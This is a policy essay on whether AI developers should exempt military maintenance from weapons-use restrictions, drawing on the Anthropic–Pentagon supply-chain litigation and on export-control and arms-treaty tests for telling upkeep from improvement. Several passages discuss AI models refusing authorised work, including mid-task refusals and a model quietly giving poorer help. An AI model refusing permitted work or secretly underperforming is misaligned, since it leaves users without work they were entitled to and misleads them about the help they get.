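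Maintenance was not in dispute. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic later told the court of appeals that it had offered to drop every restriction except the two in dispute. If that describes the offer fully, a Pentagon depot could have used Claude to maintain its missiles, even though Anthropic's public policy restricts much of that work.

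The Pentagon refused the offer. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth then labeled the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the labels in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit court of appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
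| Law behind the label | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the Pentagon, by two judges to one |
| On motive | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism | Anthropic's good intentions make no difference |
| Effect | Struck down this label and the government-wide ban | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their Pentagon work |

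After both rulings, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed similar rulings before.

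### What the courts found about refused tasks

The California court's history of Anthropic's government work describes only one episode of refused tasks, at a civilian agency. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and other firms to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

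The court also found that Anthropic has no access to Claude Gov once the government has installed it, so the company cannot see how the Pentagon uses the model or switch it off. Its usage limits there are only promises in a contract. By the end of the case, the government had conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

The D.C. Circuit majority was more worried about what Anthropic does before delivery. Judge Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority noted that Anthropic says it builds restrictions into Claude. It thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design the model to refuse work the Pentagon considers authorised by contract, according to Associated Press'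 *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Both courts have a point. A developer with no access cannot interrupt a repair on a whim, but a model's training can still lead it to refuse a task on a sealed military network as easily as anywhere else. Neither the CDC episode nor the judges' warning provides an example of a refusal that put soldiers in danger.

Part of the majority's concern would also apply to any supplier. At the hearing in May, Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description applies equally to Claude and to models whose makers accept every lawful use. Dropping a restriction removes one cause of refusals but does not reduce the models' general unpredictability.

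### What this would mean for maintenance

On the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a model trained by its developer to refuse weapons maintenance would also be a problem for the Pentagon, perhaps a bigger one, because armed forces can go a long time without needing an autonomous weapon but repair things every day. The majority held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why, so a sincere objection to helping with missiles would be no defence. Exempting upkeep would remove much of this conflict.

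Exempting upkeep wouldn't remove all of the harm to allies, because the model would still have to decide which requests count as upkeep. Suppose a depot engineer has spent three months using a model to analyse battery failures. She then asks it to design a replacement, and it refuses because the new battery looks like an improvement. She may be worse off than under a ban on all weapons work, which would have led her to plan without AI from the start. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, complained of the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. A vague exemption creates much more of that uncertainty than a clear ban does.

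The danger of a refusal depends on the job. Most maintenance happens in workshops, where a refusal means delay, a return to the manual or a call to another supplier. A refusal could be much more dangerous for a ship's crew trying to restore a failed radar with missiles on the way, or for a team halfway through draining a leaking fuel tank. For these jobs, an open refusal at the start is far safer than one in the middle. It would be worst if the model kept answering but quietly gave poorer help, because the crew would not know to look elsewhere.

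Enforcing an exemption also conflicts with being a dependable supplier. To enforce an exemption for upkeep, a developer must be able to see the customer's work and stop it if it goes beyond upkeep. Yet the government's original case against Anthropic relied on the claim that the company had such access. With less access, a developer is less able to interrupt the customer's work, but it must rely more on the customer's word that the work is only upkeep.

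The government's response to the dispute may have disrupted maintenance more than Anthropic's two restrictions did. Neither restriction would have stopped a contractor from using Claude to read engine records, but the label that the D.C. Circuit upheld lets the Pentagon stop this if the records are for Pentagon work. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's summary, reports that government lawyers had said contractors could still use Claude to write software for military systems under the other label, which the California court struck down. Nobody seems to have measured how any of this affected repairs.

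Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. If so, its forces depend on Claude less than the rhetoric suggests. A refusal could do more harm to a small ally with one supplier and no laboratories of its own.

### Reducing the harm without a general exemption

Most of the danger to forces that rely on an AI tool comes from surprise, which a developer can reduce without exempting anything by promising existing military customers a notice period before any new restriction applies to them. Anthropic announced its latest usage policy about five weeks before it took effect. That is ample time for an office to change its chatbot, but probably too little for a depot that has to test and approve new maintenance software. The Pentagon apparently wanted longer, because even as it banned other contractors from using Claude, it required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up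 to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Transition support would also help. During the negotiations, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon off Claude if it preferred another supplier. A contract could make such an offer binding by requiring the developer to leave the installed model unchanged while the customer switches, let crews finish repairs they have begun, and hand over records in a format another system can read. The customer also has duties, mainly to keep people who can do the job without the tool.

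If a developer gives six months' notice before it stops supporting an air force that is bombing civilians, it helps with the bombing for six more months. A developer might therefore promise long notice for changes to its own rules but keep the right to stop quickly when it has good evidence of serious violations. Even then, it could continue work that prevents accidents, such as dealing with a fuel leak.

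Naming the recipients would work better for allies who share or need equipment than exempting upkeep everywhere. A developer could agree to help Ukraine's army repair particular howitzers, or to help the NATO members that patrol the Baltic maintain particular aircraft, and set a date to review each arrangement. It should name the weapon as well as the country, because "defensive" support for Saudi Arabia could have been limited to anti-aircraft missiles but in practice included much more. The developer would have to make political judgments that many engineers would rather avoid, and it would sometimes get them wrong. A general exemption avoids those judgments, but it helps every owner of weapons.

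## How to tell upkeep from improvement

Any exemption, whether it covers every owner of weapons or only named allies, needs a test that separates upkeep from improvement. Governments have needed such tests for decades to decide which repairs an exporter may do without a licence, which jobs belong in a government depot, and when changes to an old missile make it a new one. Nobody wrote the resulting rules with AI in mind, and each reflects the problem its drafters had. A developer or legislator can still borrow from them, but should know what each one covers and misses.

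### Restoring the weapon to what it was

American companies normally need a government-approved agreement before they maintain weapons for foreign forces or train those forces to do it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions for training and military service* waives this requirement, within limits, for NATO countries, Australia, Japan and Sweden. The companies may inspect, test, calibrate and repair weapons, including by overhaul and "one-to-one replacement" of defective parts. They may not make any change that "enhances the performance or capability of the defense article", but they may make changes that bring gains "only in the reliability or maintainability" of the weapon, such as a longer average time between failures.

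The depot engineer's simpler jobs, such as recalibrating the test bench or fitting an identical battery, would clearly count as upkeep. A new battery that keeps for fifteen years instead of eight would count as a gain in reliability, though it is debatable whether a redesigned battery is a one-to-one replacement. A battery that lets the missile fly further would not count as upkeep.

The waiver also limits what the company may explain. The technical data that goes with the work may not include source code, design methodology, engineering analysis or manufacturing know-how. A mechanic can fit a battery without any of these, but the engineer wanted to know why her batteries fail, and answering that well takes engineering analysis. If a developer copied this rule word for word, its model could tell a depot which part to replace but not what was wrong with it, which most depots would want to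 know. The reason for the exclusion is that someone who understands exactly why a part fails is well on the way to designing a better one.

The US government does not rely on the restoration test alone, even for close allies. The waiver does not apply to chemical and biological agents, naval nuclear propulsion, the hottest parts of gas turbine engines, or anything in the annex of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among states to limit the spread of longer-range missiles. Other lawful customers get a waiver only for training in basic maintenance, which excludes depot work. A separate exemption for spare parts, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids using the parts "to enhance the capability" of the weapon. The parts must go to a user the government has already approved, and the exporter must certify on the shipping papers that the exemption applies.

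The restoration test needs a clear baseline, so the approved configuration should record what the army accepted into service, not what the manufacturer promised. Suppose the manufacturer promised a missile with a range of 100 kilometres, but the army accepted it knowing that it flew only 80. Engineers who later get it to 100 could say they are repairing an old defect, but neighbouring countries would face a missile that flies a quarter further than before.

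The test also blocks some changes that a cautious owner would want, such as a safer explosive that the weapon never had.

### Giving only what the repair needs

Some 40 states coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement. The General Technology Note in the Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) exempts from export controls technology that is "the minimum necessary for the installation, operation, maintenance (checking) or repair" of lawfully exported items. The note covers dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, but the section on weapons technology contains the same exemption. The member states last amended the lists in December 2025, according to the Arrangement's *Control Lists*.

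An official applying this test examines the help being given, not the weapon. Suppose the neighbouring country bought its missiles lawfully. The manufacturer may give it the battery test procedure and the list of fault codes, because nobody can check a battery without them. The manufacturer may not hand over the missile's full electrical design, even if the country promises not to modify the missiles.

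The exemption covers less work than the American waiver does. The Munitions List controls technology for "overhaul or refurbishing" as well as for maintenance and repair, but the exemption does not extend to overhaul or refurbishing. Instructions for stripping and rebuilding an engine therefore remain controlled, while an American company may overhaul the same engine for a NATO ally without an agreement. A drafter who exempts "maintenance" without saying how extensive the work may be leaves it unclear whether overhaul is exempt.

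"Minimum" is also vague, because an experienced technician may need only one line from a manual while a new recruit may need an explanation of how the whole circuit works. Chatbots make the test harder to apply, since a user can ask twenty modest follow-up questions and end up with far more information than the repair required. Whoever applies the test has to consider the whole conversation.

The same lists define "development" as "all stages prior to serial production", including design research, design analyses and prototype testing. By that definition, the missile is long past development, but a substitute battery for it is still in development. An AI policy that bans weapons development should specify whether the ban applies to the weapon as a whole or to each part.

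### When repair counts as use

Most of these rules treat maintenance as separate from using a weapon. American export rules for dual-use goods instead count maintenance as part of "use". The government's *Deemed Exports FAQs* define "use" technology as information for operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul "and refurbishing". Because of the "and", information qualifies only if it serves all six activities. A repair manual with no information on installation would not qualify. The Munitions List joins the same six activities with "or", so information for any one of them is enough.

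OpenAI's ban on weapons "use" might therefore cover the engineer's question under the Munitions List's wording but not under the dual-use definition. A developer that takes "use" to mean firing the weapon should say so.

A company asked export officials whether it could send an engineer abroad to repair a product if he passed on no knowledge to the customer. The Bureau of Export Administration (2001) replied that releasing technology includes the "application to situations abroad of personal knowledge or technical experience". An AI agent that corrects a depot's software without explaining the fix is doing much the same thing as that engineer, so a limit on what a model may explain should also cover what it may do.

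### Purpose and budget

US law divides maintenance work between government depots and private contractors, so it has to define depot maintenance. The US Code's *Definition of depot-level maintenance and repair* covers work that requires "the overhaul, upgrading, or rebuilding of parts". It excludes the purchase of major modifications or upgrades "designed to improve program performance". Upgrades to parts therefore count as maintenance unless they are major and meant to improve performance. The definition also excludes buying parts for safety modifications but includes installing them.

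Congress has changed what counts as depot maintenance. A version of the definition in the US Code (2011) included "adaptive modifications or upgrades" and changes to operational software. In January 2013 Congress restored the older text and backdated the change to the end of 2011. The restored definition includes whatever software maintenance the Pentagon classified as depot work "as of July 1, 1995". A legislator who borrowed this definition for an AI rule would be adopting a settlement about who gets the work, which had nothing to do with how capable the weapons were.

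The Pentagon's financial rules contain a budget test, unlike the definition, which applies "regardless of the source of funds". Broadly, research and development money pays for redesigning a weapon to exceed its current performance. If the redesign stays within current performance, procurement money pays for it while the weapon is still in production, and operation and maintenance money pays for it afterwards. A reviewer could ask a depot which account is paying for a job. The answer is useful evidence because an official has formally chosen the account and can get into trouble for misusing the money. But the choice reflects only how the weapon's owner describes the work, and many countries have no comparable rule.

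A test based on purpose can also approve changes that improve a weapon. If the engineer's substitute battery happens to let the missile fly further, the test would still approve it because she intended only upkeep, but a neighbouring country newly within range would still have reason to worry.

### Measured limits in arms treaties

Arms-control negotiators faced the problem from the outside. Each side wanted to modernise its own missiles and stop the other from building new ones, and neither would open its design files. They settled on characteristics that the other side had some chance of checking. SALT II (1979) and START I (1991) both treated a missile as a "new type" if it differed from existing missiles in any one of these ways:

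| Characteristic | SALT II | START I |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any change | Any change |
| Type of propellant | Any change | Any change |
| Length | More than 5% | 10% or more |
| Diameter | More than 5% | 5% or more |
| Launch weight | More than 5% | 10% or more |
| Throw-weight | More than 5% | An increase of 21% or more, with a change of at least 5% in the first stage's length |

START I measured a missile's length either without its front section or for the first stage alone, and its diameter at the first stage. Throw-weight is the weight a missile can carry towards its target, including its warheads. The treaty's throw-weight threshold was generous, because a missile could carry 20 percent more than before and still count as the old type.

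Even when a rule sets numerical limits, the parties still have to agree on the figures for the old weapon. SALT II allowed each side one new type of land-based intercontinental missile. The treaty never entered into force, but both governments said they would respect it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of testing a second new type, the SS-25. The Soviet government replied that the SS-25 was a permitted modernisation of the older SS-13, and part of the dispute was about how much the SS-13 could carry.

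The baseline must also stay fixed. If each change is measured against the previous version, an owner can increase a missile's launch weight by 4 percent five times without ever exceeding a 5 percent limit, and the missile ends up about 22 percent heavier. SALT II prevented this by comparing every missile with those flight-tested by 1 May 1979.

These limits would catch a redesigned rocket but miss almost everything an AI model is likely to help with, such as new guidance software, which adds no weight. A developer could instead set limits on range, accuracy and explosive power, but it would need figures that armed forces often keep secret.

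### A fresh review after a significant change

Some rules require officials to review a weapon again after certain changes. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input, requires senior officials to approve many such weapons before development and again before fielding. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. A modification that makes an existing weapon autonomous may also require both approvals.

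This catches changes that a physical inspection would miss. An armed force may need a new review if it uses an unaltered weapon against a new kind of target. Because officials compare the weapon with what they last approved, small changes can add up to a substantial one.

International law has a similar requirement for weapons of all kinds. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to check the legality of any "new weapon, means or method of warfare". The protocol does not define when a modified weapon counts as new. The International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review existing weapons whose function has changed. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon's directive requires legal review of the "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of the weapons it covers.

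A legal reviewer decides whether an armed force can use the weapon lawfully. Doubling a missile's range without changing its warhead improves the missile, but usually leaves it as lawful as before. A developer that wants to avoid improving weapons can borrow the procedure of referring doubtful changes to someone with more information, but that person would need to decide whether the change improves the weapon rather than whether the weapon is lawful.

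### The W76-1 and its fuze

NNSA's terms come closest to the distinction an exemption needs. It calls a change to a warhead an "alteration" if the warhead's operational capability stays the same, and a "modification" if it changes. An alteration can still be expensive and complicated. When NNSA replaced the fuze and some other parts of the W88 submarine warhead, it classed the programme as an alteration.

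The life extension of another submarine warhead, the W76, suggests that such a label can cover a large improvement. NNSA refurbished about 1,600 of these warheads to keep them in service until 2040 or later, and the refurbished version, the W76-1, received a new fuze, the device that arms the warhead and sets it off. Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017), in *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability*, argued that this fuze made the warhead far better at destroying missile silos and other hardened targets. They estimated that it had raised the killing power of the US ballistic missile force "by a factor of roughly three", and that all the warheads on American submarines could destroy such targets by 2017, up from about 20 percent a decade earlier.

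Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (2017) reports that the NNSA denied in a fact sheet that the programme provided "new military capabilities", and that an NNSA source stood by the denial. Britain's Ministry of Defence, which uses the fuze on its own submarine warheads, said the old fuze was "becoming obsolete" and that the warhead's destructive power had not changed.

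A warhead can become more likely to destroy its target without becoming more powerful, so the British statement can be true and still leave out the most important point. American officials had been more open about this. FAS's *Small Fuze Big Effect* contrasts the British account with a 1997 Department of Energy plan, in which the fuze's purpose was to let the W76 exploit the greater accuracy of a newer missile. Pentagon budget papers for 2016 referred to "an efficient hard target kill capability", as Physics Today also reports.

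The size of the estimate is easier to dispute than its direction. Kristensen and colleagues apply the factor of three in one place to the whole ballistic missile force and in another only to the part that received the fuze. The narrower claim is more defensible, because the W88 already had comparable technology and the land-based missiles did not get the new fuze. The factor is also the number of old warheads needed to match one new one against the hardest silos, so it does not mean that three times as many silos would be destroyed. Their calculation depends on assumptions about missile accuracy and silo strength that outsiders cannot fully check.

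Kristensen and colleagues' conclusion that the United States was acquiring the means for a disarming first strike needs further assumptions, because Russia also has missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. They thought Russia might realistically be able to keep 400 to 500 warheads at sea in future, and a first strike that missed those would leave Russia with a large force.

NNSA could perhaps defend its denial by arguing that the capability was not new to the arsenal, since the W88 already had it. But by that reasoning, an owner could upgrade every weapon to match its best one without creating a new capability. An exemption's definition of improvement should therefore apply to each type of weapon separately. By that standard, the fuze improved the W76. NNSA's own numbering also suggests this, because the "1" in W76-1 marks a modification.

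The other tests give mixed results. The fuze would fail the restoration test because it gave the W76 a new capability. It would not make the missile a new type under the treaties, whose tests measure the missile's size and weight. A reviewer who considered only the fuze's purpose could call it upkeep, because the old fuze was ageing, or improvement, because the new one also served a military aim.

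Kristensen (2017), in *Warhead "Super-Fuze" Increases Targeting Capability Of US SSBN Force*, called the rest of the programme an "otherwise legitimate life-extension". That suggests judging mixed programmes by whether the owner could have replaced the worn part without adding the new ability. If so, a developer can help with the replacement and refuse the addition. Sometimes this isn't possible, because the old electronics are unavailable and every modern substitute performs better. The reviewer then has to decide whether the engineers can limit the substitute to the old performance, and whether they have any reason to.

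### Software that mixes repairs with new functions

Upkeep and improvement are harder to separate in software because armed forces usually install changes in batches. A release for the missile might contain 40 changes, of which 34 correct errors, 4 close security holes, and 2 let the missile recognise a kind of ship it could not recognise before. The programmers would have tested all 40 together, so the depot could not simply leave out the last two.

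It would be better for a reviewer to judge each change in a missile's software release separately than to classify the release as a whole. Treating it all as upkeep because most of it is would let programmers add any new function alongside enough corrections, and treating it all as improvement would leave the missile's security holes unfixed. If 38 of 40 changes count as upkeep, the AI should work only on those 38. The programmers could write the other two without it, though they would have to keep those changes apart from the start. Where changes share so much code that nobody can separate them, the reviewer should treat them together as an improvement.

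A reviewer can test each change by asking which existing requirement the missile was failing to meet. If the approved configuration says that the missile must ignore civilian radio signals and it sometimes doesn't, a change that fixes this is a repair. A change that lets the missile recognise a new kind of ship is an improvement if no requirement mentions that kind of ship. A requirement the army waived when it accepted the missile shouldn't count as an existing requirement.

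Updates that respond to an enemy are harder to classify. Suppose the other side changes its radar so that the missile no longer recognises it. The missile has not deteriorated, but it is less useful, and new software could restore its old chance of success. That software would also let the missile do something it never could before, even though the owner would call the update upkeep. The other side could then respond with another change, so repeated updates of this kind would amount to an arms race. The Pentagon's directive lists enemy countermeasures among the differences that can require a new review. An exemption should treat such software as an improvement too, except where the approved design already provides for routine updates to stored data. Even that exception needs a limit, since new data can sometimes give a missile new targets.

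The Pentagon has struggled to divide up software work. Since fiscal year 2021, Congress has allowed some of its software programmes to pay for development, purchase and support from a single account, partly because programmers do all three continuously. A single account makes sense for a programme manager, but it removes the budget label that a reviewer might have used to tell upkeep from improvement.

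Software is easier to judge than hardware in one respect, because a model asked to correct a program can often read both the old version and the proposed change, whereas it never sees a missile's battery. It can list what the changed program would do differently and ask the user to match each difference to a defect report. It might miss an effect that appears only when the program runs inside the missile, so guidance and targeting code still needs human review.

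### Availability without any change to the weapon

An air force can also become stronger without changing its aircraft. Suppose it has 100 fighters and 55 of them are available on an average day. Better forecasts and quicker repairs raise that to 65. Without better upkeep, it would have to buy about 18 more fighters to get the same gain, because only 55 percent of the new ones would be available on an average day (10 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 18).

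The F-35 shows how large the effect of upkeep could be. GAO found that one in four were fully mission capable (fit for every mission they are supposed to fly), against a target of 65 percent. In a fleet of 100, reaching that target would make 40 more jets ready. Getting 40 more ready jets at the one-in-four rate would require buying another 160. These figures don't measure how much of the gap AI could close.

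None of the legal tests would stop this. The American waiver for allies expressly allows gains in reliability and maintainability. SALT II and START I limited the number and type of weapons, not the share in working order. The wording of the tests is accurate for each fighter, which has exactly the capability that the air force accepted, but the neighbour now faces ten more working fighters.

A drafter could try to close this gap by letting AI restore a fleet to its planned availability but not raise it higher. The planned figure might be as well documented as any other part of the design, but the owner sets it and can raise it. Mechanics would also have to stop using an AI forecast once it had brought the fleet up to plan, and they might then miss a dangerous crack. Anyone who objects to making more weapons available objects to upkeep itself, because every successful repair makes at least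 one more available.

It is more honest to count higher availability as upkeep and admit that it can make an armed force considerably stronger. Concerns about a particular air force belong in the decision about which customers to serve.

### What a model or a reviewer can see

A rule is of little use if the person or model applying it lacks the facts it depends on. A model normally sees the user's messages, any attached files, and its own answer. A human reviewer at the developer may also see the contract and can ask the customer for documents.

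| Test | Facts needed | What a model can see in a request |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration | The approved configuration and the proposed change | Both, if the user supplies them |
| Minimum necessary | The repair and the help it requires | Most of it, including its own answer |
| Purpose and budget | Why the owner wants the work and who pays | Only what the user claims |
| Measured limits | Old and new performance figures | Sometimes, in a specification |
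| Fresh review | What officials approved before | Rarely |
| Alteration or modification | The officials' judgement of the change | At most, the label |

The minimum-necessary test suits a model best, because the model controls how much help it gives. It can explain test results for a missile's battery without offering to redesign the battery. On its own, this test is too weak, because a request to extend the missile's range also has a minimum necessary answer. The model must therefore first decide whether the job is a repair.

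Restoration is the best test for that decision, and for many requests the model can apply it without secret documents. Searching a manual, finding a supplier of the original part or forecasting a failure doesn't change the design, so the model can treat such work as upkeep unless something in the request suggests otherwise. If the user wants something new, such as a redesigned part or changed code, the model needs the approved configuration to apply the test.

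Suppose the engineer asks for a replacement battery and attaches specifications showing that the old one ran for 90 seconds and the new one must run for 120. The model can't tell from the specifications alone whether the change would improve the missile. If the missile's fuel lasts only 80 seconds and it can't glide usefully afterwards, a longer-lasting battery adds no range, and she may want the margin because batteries lose capacity in storage. If the missile can keep steering after its fuel runs out, the extra 30 seconds might let it reach targets it couldn't reach before.

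The model should help her explain the requirement, then pass the design work to a reviewer. The reviewer can ask for the missile's approved range and the calculation of its range with the new battery. If the two ranges match, the battery is upkeep, regardless of its label or which account pays for it. If the customer won't show the documents, the reviewer can offer help with a battery that runs for 90 seconds.

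## How an exemption becomes a loophole

A reviewer can judge the depot engineer's new battery only from the documents she sends. Opponents of a sustainment exemption expect people to learn which documents will get a project approved. If upkeep is the only weapons work that AI may help with, anyone with a weapons project has a reason to call it upkeep, and some will do so in good faith.

### Four routes

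The simplest way to exploit an exemption for upkeep is to label an upgrade as a repair. An office that wants a missile to fly further can ask for a "replacement" motor and get the extra range from the modern part. Nobody has to lie, because the old motor often is wearing out, as the W76 warhead's old fuze was. Suppliers can also make it hard to tell upkeep from new production, since one factory may make the same part for repairs and for new weapons. Britain's exemption for F-35 parts covered both uses.

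Small changes to a missile's range or launch weight can also add up. Suppose a rule lets AI help with any change that increases the range by no more than 5 percent over the latest version. Engineers could add 4 percent five times, increasing the range by about 22 percent in total without breaking the rule.

| Change | Range | Gain over the latest version | Gain over the approved configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
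| None | 100 km | – | – |
| First | 104.0 km | 4% | 4.0% |
| Second | 108.2 km | 4% | 8.2% |
| Third | 112.5 km | 4% | 12.5% |
| Fourth | 117.0 km | 4% | 17.0% |
| Fifth | 121.7 km | 4% | 21.7% |

Every change passes, yet the area the missile can reach grows by 48 percent, because area rises with the square of the range. A limit measured from the approved configuration would stop the second change, but only if that configuration is the one in force when the restriction began. Otherwise the army could accept the 104-kilometre missile as its new standard and measure the next change from there.

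Skills, tools and data can move from permitted work to forbidden work. A depot might train an AI model to predict cracks in old rocket casings. The same model would help design new casings, and so would the engineers who learned from using it.

Finally, people can split a job until no single request looks like development. Large engineering projects already work this way, with one team calculating how heat spreads, another picking an adhesive, and few people seeing the whole design. A model may therefore help develop a weapon even if no one tries to deceive it.

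Imagining all of this doesn't show how often it would happen. The history of arms control offers some evidence, because governments have several times restricted weapons but exempted the upkeep of existing ones.

### Battleships after 1922

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed a treaty in Washington that froze their battleship fleets. The text, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), names the ships each navy could keep and, with a few exceptions, forbids new ones for ten years. Because aircraft and submarines would improve in that time, the treaty let navies rebuild the old ships to defend against both. They could thicken the decks against bombs and add bulges, outer compartments that absorb a torpedo's explosion. These changes could add up to 3,000 tons to each ship.

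The negotiators tried to prevent more ambitious changes by barring navies from altering a ship's side armour, or the number, calibre or general type of mounting of its main guns. An exception let France and Italy fit thicker armour and larger guns, and another let Britain finish the armour work it had begun on one ship, the Renown.

The generous allowance let the United States add a total of 54,000 tons to the 18 battleships it kept, about the weight of one and a half of the largest new battleships the treaty permitted.

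Navies used the clause for its intended purpose and for other changes. The US Navy gave its older battleships bulges and thicker decks. While the ships were in dock, it also replaced coal-fired boilers with oil-fired ones and altered the main guns on several ships to fire at a higher angle, which increased their range. Britain objected that the gun changes broke the treaty, and the US government disagreed. Japan rebuilt its Kongo-class ships with bulges and longer-ranged guns, and in the 1930s it gave them new engines that raised their speed from about 26 knots to 30. Italy used its exception to enlarge the guns of two old battleships, and it also lengthened the ships and gave them new engines.

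Apart from the permitted exceptions, navies mostly kept to the limits that a rival could count, such as the number and calibre of guns. They improved range and speed, which the clause did not mention. The clause's opening words allowed reconstruction only for defence against air and submarine attack, so a strict reading should have ruled out new engines. But a limit based on purpose was hard to enforce once a ship was in dock for a permitted reason. The naval treaty of 1936 again relied on a countable limit. Its text, in a paper held by the National Library of New Zealand, forbids navies to fit larger guns when a ship is "reconstructed or modernized" if its existing guns already exceed the new calibre limit.

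The clause was a loophole, but it did not destroy the treaty. Countries could use it to rebuild old battleships but not to build new ones.

The negotiators were stricter about certain Pacific island bases. The United States, Britain and Japan could repair and replace worn-out weapons there, as was customary in peacetime, but could not expand ship-repair facilities, presumably because a large dockyard near the enemy makes a fleet stronger. An AI tool that greatly speeds up repairs has a similar effect, so a drafter worried about it could limit how much help AI provides as well as what kind.

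### The ban on small warheads

In 1993 the US Congress banned research and development that "could lead to" a new American nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's. Supporters feared that such small warheads would blur the difference between conventional and nuclear war. The ban, known as Spratt-Furse after the two members of Congress who wrote it, exempted changes to existing weapons that addressed "safety and reliability concerns". It also exempted the design of devices for nuclear tests and research into what other countries or terrorists might build.

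If the safety exemption had been an easy way around the ban, the weapons laboratories could have used it to develop a small warhead. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon Initiatives*, a 2004 briefing for Congress, describes no such case and notes that the United States had designed no new warhead of any size since the 1980s.

Officials seem instead to have been too cautious. In 1999 the Department of Energy's chief lawyer advised that the legality of any work on low-yield weapons was "highly fact dependent". That left it unclear whether the department could even help the Pentagon study ways to attack deep bunkers, and Congress had to pass a provision expressly allowing it. In 2003 the Bush administration complained that the ban had a "chilling effect" on scientists. The administration had a motive to exaggerate because it wanted the ban repealed, but the ban's wording supports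 the complaint, since almost any experiment on metals "could lead to" a warhead. An AI restriction with the same phrase might make a cautious developer refuse the engineer's question about her batteries.

Spratt-Furse is still weak evidence that exemptions are safe, because few people had much reason to abuse its exemption. The military value of the small warheads it covered was uncertain. George Miller of Lawrence Livermore said that most of the low-yield designs that would substantially reduce unintended damage had yields above five kilotons. The more tempting projects fell outside the ban. The W76 was too powerful to be covered, so the ban did not stop the new fuze. By 2003 the government was also studying how to convert an existing bomb to burrow into the ground before exploding.

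Congress repealed the ban in November 2003, but required the Department of Energy to get specific approval before it began engineering development of a low-yield weapon. Representative Spratt had told the House that the administration "basically won that argument" over research, according to the record on GovInfo. The new rule depended on the stage of the work, so officials who follow numbered phases could tell when they needed permission. That kind of rule is less useful for an AI model, because a question about an adhesive looks the same in a feasibility study and in full development.

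The debate also produced some evidence on whether upkeep preserves design skills. An expert panel on the stockpile reported in 1999 that the weapons complex should take on design tasks to "exercise and sustain the capability to produce new weapon designs". The Bush administration also wanted new studies to train young designers. These tasks and studies would have been unnecessary if maintaining old warheads were enough to preserve those skills, which suggests that upkeep is poor training for designers. However, the panel and the administration both favoured more design work, so they may have overstated the problem.

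Tools and data, such as warhead simulations, probably transfer more easily than skills. A report from Livermore's Center for Global Security Research (2024) has one chapter on confidence in existing warheads and the next on the future ability to certify new ones.

Another American law fixed the baseline but still left a gap. From 2002 the Department of Energy had to ask Congress separately for money to develop new or modified warheads. Amendment notes on Justia show that the law exempted life extensions, defined as work to ensure that warheads "retain the ability to meet" the military requirements they had when they first entered the stockpile. This baseline could not rise over time, but it was only a minimum, so a warhead with a much better fuze would still meet it. Congress removed the exception in 2009. An AI rule with a similar baseline should also prohibit the weapon from exceeding its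 approved performance.

### Small nuclear tests

Congress had also tried an exemption for nuclear tests. ADST (2016), a collection of American diplomats' recollections, describes the 1992 law that suspended US testing for a year. After that, Congress would pay for at most 15 more tests, and only for safety and reliability. The president had to apply for each one, and British tests in Nevada counted towards the total. The United States carried out none. The fixed number and the separate application for each test made this exemption hard to expand, although political opposition to testing probably mattered more.

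When talks on a worldwide test ban began in 1994, the five recognised nuclear powers wanted it to allow some small explosions. They discussed in private how large these could be. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks, gives the limit each reportedly favoured, in TNT equivalent.

| State | Largest explosion to allow |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms |
| Britain | About 45 kilograms |
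| Russia | 10 tons |
| France | 100 to 300 tons |
| China | Perhaps 500 tons, if the others insisted on a limit above zero |

The American figure came from a safety standard. Designers considered a warhead safe against a sharp blow if the chance of a nuclear yield above 1.8 kilograms was less than one in a million. China's figure was more than 250,000 times as large, although it publicly held that the treaty should allow no military explosions. By the summer of 1995, the Pentagon was also pressing for 500 tons.

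Explosions of that size could do much more than check safety. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, physicists at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, calculated that tests of 100 to 200 tons would let designers study fusion and partly check new warheads. In August 1995 JASON concluded that small tests would add only marginally to the stockpile's safety. The exemption would therefore have helped weapon design more than safety. Preparations for a tiny test could also look much like those for a forbidden one.

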